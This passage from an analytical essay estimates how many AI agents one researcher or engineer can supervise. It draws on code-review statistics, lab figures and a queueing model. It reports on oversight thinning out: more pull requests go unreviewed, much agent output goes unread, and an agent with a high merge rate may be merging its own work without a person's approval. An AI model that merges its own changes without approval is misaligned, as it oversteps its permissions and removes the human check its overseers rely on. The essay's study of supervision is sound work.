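The number of pull requests tripled while the share with a written comment fell by almost half, so the number with a comment rose by about two thirds. The number with a comment per reviewer rose by only about a tenth. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful checking therefore grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, as the checking formula would predict. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed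 rose roughly ninefold.

It isn't clear how much harm this did. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These coarse measures of quality can miss faults that take months to appear and code that works but is hard to maintain. If the earlier reviews rarely caught serious problems, dropping some of them may have done little harm.

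AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. Late in the study, the company began letting AI systems approve some changes automatically. As recently as March 2026, Platform Engineering (2026) reported that Arcolano said no company in Jellyfish's data let agents send code to production without human review.

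### What merge rates show

If reviewers reject more of the agents' work, each accepted change takes more of their time. According to Tessl, about 80% of human-written pull requests are eventually merged, compared with about 60% of AI-written ones. If every pull request gets one review and all reviews take equally long, reviewers spend about a third more time per accepted change on AI-written work than on human-written work.

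Other sources disagree about the size of the gap. Dev Interrupted's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* reports that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones, citing figures from LinearB, another company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. A study by He and colleagues found no gap at their firm when it compared changes by the same author in the same month. For public projects, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports merge rates from 43.3% for Jules, Google's agent, to 91.5% for Claude Code.

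Much of this variation probably comes from who uses the agents and how. A developer who asks three agents to attempt the same fix, merges the best one and closes the other two has a merge rate of 33%, even if everything went to plan. A high rate can also mislead. Amplifying warns that an agent with a high merge rate and a low review rate may be merging its own work without a person's approval.

Public AI research code shows a similar problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from contributors the study calls fleet operators.

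Running many agents is unlikely to be the only cause of the low review rate. The same contributors had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, possibly because they work on small projects with nobody available to review their code. But their rate has fallen by at least 20 percentage points since then, while the rate for work without AI has stayed about the same, so the growth of automation may well have contributed.

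### From written code to released software

After a pull request is merged, somebody still has to combine the changes, test the whole program and release it. Johnston and colleagues cite work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who measured output at several stages of this process. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, and some may have gone into experiments that nobody meant to release. But much of it was probably waiting for people to review it, fit it together or decide whether users wanted it. The pull requests that He and colleagues counted come before a release, so the doubling they found is compatible with a much smaller rise in finished software.

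A research group could see the same pattern. Its agents might run three times as many ablation studies while the number of findings the group trusts enough to build on rises by only a third.

### Why some engineers can direct dozens of agents

A few engineers report working with far more agents than the users in these studies. One went from two agents to a dozen within eleven weeks in 2026. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used about 50 agent workflows under one engineer. People are more likely to publish accounts of successful projects, so these cases show what is possible on suitable work, not what most developers could do.

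The formula with checking shows how the same person could have such different spans. The table keeps the helping time at half an hour, as in the running case. The other values are illustrative and don't come from any of these projects.

| Work | Agent's time per task | Exception share | Checking time | Agents | Tasks settled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 30 minutes | 40% | 6 minutes | 1.9 | 3.8 |
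| Running case with checking | 2 hours | 40% | 6 minutes | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Careful review | 2 hours | 40% | 30 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| Careful review, better agents | 2 hours | 10% | 30 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| Tests do most of the checking | 2 hours | 5% | 1 minute | 49 | 24 |

Short tasks can explain why many developers run only one or two agents. An agent that finishes in half an hour soon needs its developer again, even if it is very reliable. If the tasks took three hours each and the other values in the first row stayed the same, the developer could direct 11.5 agents instead of 1.9. However, longer tasks would probably also take longer to check.

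Careful review gives a span of four, the same as the supposed limit. In this example, the span is four because checking a finished task takes as long as answering a question, not because of how many projects a person can keep in mind. It stays at four however rarely the agents ask questions.

A port can fall in the last row because it rewrites a program that already works. The old version shows most of what the new one should do, so agents have fewer reasons to ask. Existing tests can also check each piece, and an agent that fails a test can try again without involving anyone. With an exception rate of 5% and a minute of human checking per task, one person could direct about 49 agents. But the 50 workflows in the Bun port may not all have run at once, and the engineer may have directed them as a group.

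Agents can also coordinate among themselves to some extent. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, put ten engineers in a room to see how far they could get with agents. The engineers accidentally rediscovered an old idea about coordination. The title seems to refer to the blackboard, a design from early AI research in which programs post partial results in one place for all of them to read. If agents can find what they need there, they have less reason to ask a person.

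Passing the tests doesn't always make a change acceptable, so people still need to do some checking. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain software projects to review 296 AI-written changes to code from a well-known benchmark, which grades changes by running automated tests. The share of changes the maintainers would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. They could reject a change for not doing its job, breaking other code or being poorly written.

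METR had already adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they approved only 68% of them. So some of the work that a developer sends back may have been good enough.

An ablation study has fewer ready-made tests than a port, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A research group can still automate part of the checking. A test that confirms the module is missing from the trained model would catch the settings-file error described earlier before the researcher saw the report. If it cut her checking time from 15 minutes to six, it would save her seven and a half hours over fifty studies. She would still have to judge whether the learning rate gave both versions a fair chance.

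## AI laboratories and an estimate for one researcher

Most information about AI agents in AI research comes from the laboratories that build and use them. Outsiders can check few of the laboratories' figures, most of which measure agents, hours or money because these are easier to count than trustworthy results.

### Agents per employee

Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform in August 2026, and Inc. Russia puts Anthropic's staff at more than 3,500. That is about 8.6 agents per employee, which is close to the ten in the running case only by coincidence.

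Wilmers, Catipon and two colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, used the company's records, staff surveys and 17 interviews to study how its employees work with agents. Two of the four are economists at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Their findings show that the number of agents per person depends heavily on which people and agents are counted. Technical departments have 56% of the staff, so if those people direct all the agents, each has about 15. In interactive sessions, Claude spends around 80% of the time waiting for a person, as TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports. If 80% of the 30,000 agents are likewise waiting, 6,000 are working, or 1.7 per employee.

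An average would hide large differences between researchers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company uses more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000.

Anthropic's other headline figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, doesn't give a span either, because it doesn't include how long the supervision takes. If a person spends 15 minutes supervising each task that Claude leads, 26 tasks take six and a half hours. At two minutes each, they take 52 minutes.

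### Hours of agent work per hour of human work

Both laboratories also compare the hours worked by agents and by people. This ratio is closer to a span of control, and it gives an upper limit on the human attention the agents can have received. If agents work six hours for every hour a person works, each agent-hour gets at most ten minutes of human time on average.

| Group | Agent hours per hour of human work | Most human time per agent hour |
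|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research organization, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | 19 minutes |
| Anthropic, all employees, August 2026 | 6 | 10 minutes |
| Running case | 10 | 6 minutes |
| Anthropic's research organizations, August 2026 | 19 | 3 minutes |

The Anthropic figures cover agents that employees direct. Wilmers and colleagues give the ratio for all employees, and *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in the Financial Express, gives the ratio for research.

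Agents can work at night and at weekends, so a ratio of 19 agent-hours to each hour of a 40-hour week could come from four or five agents that never stop, rather than 19 that somebody watches at once. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 amounts to about 25 agent-hours for each eight-hour working day, or one agent running around the clock. The hours also include computing and tool use whether or not they produce anything useful, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

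Researchers at one laboratory probably can't direct six times as many agents as researchers at the other. The two companies do similar work with models of similar ability, so differences in how they count probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI's count of researchers, for example, includes everyone in its research organization, even managers and people who maintain the computing systems. The ratios also show how much attention agents could have received, which may be less than they needed.

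### OpenAI's automated research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also treats the 3.1 ratio as a measure of how much work the company hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

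The most useful figure for estimating a span is how often people intervene. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI system classified the sessions, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome.

An intervention differs slightly from an exception, because a researcher may step in when the agent hasn't asked for help and may have to do so several times in one task. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, which took up somebody's time. For work of this length, an exception share of 50% is therefore, if anything, probably too low.

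OpenAI also has some evidence that agents are taking over the work of human solvers. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked them instead. In Garicano's terms, these questions were exceptions that researchers passed to specialists, and agents now seem to answer many of them. High-level planning, however, still accounts for very little of what the agents write.

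### Employees who manage agents

NDTV reports that an engineer at Anthropic compared the job to dealing with "an army of Claudes" that all need attention at once. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

The finding that agents spend 80% of session time waiting is weaker evidence for this than it seems. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the figure as 80% of the *delays* in sessions, which would be a much smaller problem if delays were rare. Even if agents wait 80% of the time, their supervisors may not be overloaded. An agent that asks a question at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning has waited 15 hours, however little its supervisor had to do. In the queue model, the researcher in the running case would need 50 agents before they spent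 80% of their time waiting for her. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the company.

The agents are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Some employees have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests. This should save more time if the sorting agent can see the whole queue, because Wang and colleagues showed that the best order depends on all the agents waiting. They recommend coordinating questions centrally and counting the attention each one uses against its value. In their trial with language-model agents, when the person was rarely available and searching used many resources, agents using this method asked 3.0 questions for every four tasks, compared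 with 4.0 under a policy that ignored the other agents.

Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for activities such as writing specifications for groups of agents, reviewing their performance and having one agent check another. According to Inc. Russia, meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein reports that the share is highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. So some of the growth in agents per person comes from agents that help manage other agents and do no research themselves.

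People need this help because they can't read everything their agents write. The study estimates that reading a week's output from one engineer's or researcher's agents would take 424 hours at 250 words a minute. Someone who spent a 40-hour work week only reading would get through less than a tenth of it.

If the ratio of 19 agent-hours to one human hour applies to the same people, each hour of an agent's work produces text that takes about 33 minutes to read. Reading everything from a two-hour ablation study would then take 67 minutes. This is a rough upper limit on the time needed to check a task by reading, since the groups may not match exactly and much of the text is presumably code and routine progress notes that nobody needs to read.

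Researchers don't spend the whole day directing agents. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who aren't managers spend 16% more. The company tripled in size within a year, which explains part of the increase. The rest fits Liang's argument that people who produce more create more work for one another.

Engineers also committed about five times as much code per person in May 2026 as in December 2025. The study followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who did not, and the adopters' output rose sharply. This is some evidence that agents caused part of the increase, although the engineers chose whether to adopt them. The amount of code committed also doesn't measure how many of the changes a person read.

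### Results that are easy or hard to check

Two other studies from 2026 show why there can't be a single estimate for all research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but in both cases the experiments ran, and it still took people who knew the subject well to see that the results weren't good enough.

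Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues assigned automated researchers to work on measurable alignment failures, in which a model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. If a test can count how often a failure occurs, a researcher can compare the counts before and after a proposed fix without reading how the agent arrived at the fix.

However, a score helps only if it measures the right thing. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, a high score did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Somebody has to check whether a score carries over, which takes longer than reading it.

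### Inputs for three kinds of research

The estimate covers three kinds of work:

- **Experiments with an automatic score.** An agent tries to improve a model's result on a fixed test, and a program grades each attempt.
- **Experiments with a write-up.** An agent runs an ablation study and drafts a conclusion, which the researcher has to read and compare with the logs.
- **Open-ended questions.** An agent investigates, for example, why a model does badly on long documents, and it has to choose the experiments itself.

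The table gives a central value for each input and a plausible range.

| Input | Automatic score | Write-up | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's time per task | 2 hours (1–4), assumed | 2 hours (1–4), assumed | 4 hours (2–8), assumed |
| Task rate (k), from the line above | 0.5 an hour, assumed | 0.5 an hour, assumed | 0.25 an hour, assumed |
| Exception share (a) | 20% (5–40%), assumed | 40% (20–60%), assumed | 60% (50–90%), low end measured |
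| Helping time (h) | 30 minutes (15–60), assumed | 30 minutes (15–60), assumed | 1 hour (½–2), assumed |
| Checking time (v) | 2 minutes (1–6), assumed | 15 minutes (6–45), assumed | 1½ hours (½–4), assumed |

Only one of these values, the 50% at the low end for open-ended questions, comes from a measurement. It is OpenAI's intervention rate, which the company measured on its own staff and only on successful tasks. The other values are guesses, because the laboratories' published figures don't separate the time people spend answering an agent from the time they spend checking its work.

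The column for write-ups uses the running case, in which tracing a setting through the code takes 15 minutes. By the reading estimate, a researcher could read a little over a fifth of what the agent wrote in the same time. For open-ended questions, a researcher would read about two thirds in an hour and a half.

The estimate uses the formula with checking and the queue model, which allows for questions that arrive at irregular times. The researcher answers exceptions before she checks reports. The span is the largest team she can direct while being busy no more than 70% of the time, the point at which operators in earlier experiments began to perform worse.

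| | Automatic score | Write-up | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents she can direct | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Range when one input changes | 6–25 | 2–8 | 1–5 |
| Agents at work on average | 11 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Tasks settled in an eight-hour day | 44 | 14 | 3.4 |

The ranges come from changing one input at a time, so the true span could be well outside them if every input were wrong in the same direction. The estimate also assumes that the researcher spends her whole day on her agents. If meetings and her own thinking take half of it, the spans are roughly half as large.

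The third row can be compared with the laboratories' figures, because the number of agents at work is the same as agent-hours per hour of human work. OpenAI's 3.1 is close to the 3.5 for write-ups, but this supports the estimate only weakly, because different guesses could have given the same number. The 19 in Anthropic's research organizations is well above even the 11 for automatic scores. Anthropic's agents may do longer tasks or need help less often than the estimate assumes, but people may also leave much of the agents' work unread.

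### Which input matters most

The next table shows how far the span moves when each input goes from one end of its range to the other.

| Input that changes | Automatic score (12 agents) | Write-up (4 agents) | Open-ended question (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception share | 7–25 | 4 | 2–3 |
| Helping time | 7–19 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Checking time | 8–13 | 2–6 | 1–4 |
| Agent's time per task | 6–23 | 2–8 | 1–5 |

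For experiments with an automatic score, the estimate depends most on the exception share. A laboratory could improve the estimate by measuring how often agents ask for help.

For the other two kinds of work, the span depends most on how long the agent takes. But a larger team of slower agents gives the researcher about the same number of results. Checking time has the largest effect on her results per hour.

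When there is a write-up, the exception share hardly affects how many agents a researcher can direct. If agents ask for help with 20% of their tasks instead of 60%, she can still direct only four, because she has to check the tasks that no longer need an answer. For open-ended questions, she spends slightly less time on an agent that asks more often, since an answer takes an hour and a check takes an hour and a half. That holds only if she doesn't also have to check the work after answering.

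The estimate for automatic scores also assumes that a good score means a sound result. If the researcher spends an extra 15 minutes on one result in ten checking whether it holds up, the average check takes three and a half minutes instead of two, and her span falls from 12 to 10. This small reduction is worthwhile because the extra checks can catch results like the one that failed to transfer.

### Better agents on the same tasks and on harder ones

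Suppose a new model passes a quarter as many tasks up the hierarchy, so the exception shares fall from 20%, 40% and 60% to 5%, 10% and 15%. The other inputs stay the same.

Suppose the researcher then gives the new model harder work, and the exception shares return to their earlier levels. An agent takes twice as long as before on each task, and she takes twice as long on each answer and each check.

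| | Automatic score | Write-up | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agents | 12 agents, 44 tasks a day | 4 agents, 14 tasks a day | 2 agents, 3.4 tasks a day |
| Better agents, same tasks | 25 agents, 98 tasks a day | 5 agents, 19 tasks a day | 2 agents, 3.9 tasks a day |
| Better agents, harder tasks | 12 agents, 22 tasks a day | 4 agents, 7 tasks a day | 2 agents, 1.7 tasks a day |

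On the same tasks, the better agents double the number of agents one researcher can direct when a program checks the work, but barely change it otherwise. The number of agents per researcher in a laboratory could therefore rise in one kind of research and stay about the same in another.

On harder tasks, all three spans return to their original values. Everything takes twice as long, so the agents ask questions half as often and each question takes the researcher twice as long. If the new model does the harder tasks as quickly as the old model did the easy ones, the spans fall to six, two and one.

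The harder work can still be the better choice. For ablation studies, each harder task must be worth more than about 2.8 of the old ones. For automatically scored experiments, each must be worth more than about 4.5, because the better agents do so much of the old work with so little help.

The better model might also reduce checking time if its reports were clearer or the researcher came to trust them. Trust would increase her span even if the reports were unreliable. If she cut her checks on ablation studies from 15 minutes to six, she could direct six of the current agents instead of four, but the span would not measure whether she was still finding the errors.

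### The mix of researchers, AI solvers and agents

At these spans, 100 agents need about 8 researchers for automatically scored experiments, 25 for ablation studies and 50 for open-ended questions. With better agents on the same tasks, the first two numbers fall to 4 and 20, and the third stays at 50.

A laboratory can also put AI systems between the agents and the researchers. For ablation studies, suppose a stronger model solves half of the exceptions and an AI reviewer examines each finished report, so that the researcher's own check takes six minutes instead of 15.

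| Help for the researcher | Agents she can direct on ablation studies |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| AI solver | 4 |
| AI reviewer | 6 |
| Both | 8 |

When checks are long, the solver alone doesn't help, because nearly every exception it resolves becomes another report for the researcher to check. It helps a good deal once checks are short. In automatically scored experiments, where checks are short from the start, a solver that handles half of the exceptions raises her span from 12 to 18 agents without a reviewer.

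These systems add to the number of agents running. A hundred agents running ablation studies attempt 50 tasks an hour and pass 20 of them to the stronger model. If that model spends an hour on each exception, about 20 copies of it run at any time. It solves ten of the 20, which, with the 30 tasks the first agents finished, makes 40 reports an hour for the reviewers. If each review takes half an hour, that requires another 20 agents. The laboratory then has about 13 researchers and 140 agents, compared with 25 researchers and 100 agents before. The ratio of agents to researchers rises from 4 to about 11, though each researcher's span has only doubled.

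When the tasks stay the same and the agents improve, they pass only five tasks an hour up the hierarchy instead of 20. The number of solvers running falls from 20 to about five, while the number of reviewers rises slightly to 24. Each researcher can direct 11 agents, so 100 agents need about nine researchers. If the laboratory then moves to harder tasks that raise as many exceptions as before and take everyone twice as long, it again needs 20 solvers and about 13 researchers.

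All this assumes that the reviewer doesn't share the agents' blind spots. It's also doubtful that a stronger model could solve half of the exceptions for open-ended questions, since many concern what to try next. But Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step on 64% of research detours in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025, gentic.news reports.

The researchers who remain need to be able to work at the top of such a hierarchy from the start. Anthropic seems to be moving toward hiring such people. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its new technical staff. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on expertise in a particular field.

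This fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that agents take over routine work while people move to handling exceptions. But Anthropic did not introduce agents as an experiment, and its departments were also growing at very different rates, so AI may explain only part of the change. Hochstein also worries about where future senior engineers will come from. The estimate for ablation studies implies that even a laboratory with AI solvers and reviewers would need about one experienced researcher for every eight agents.
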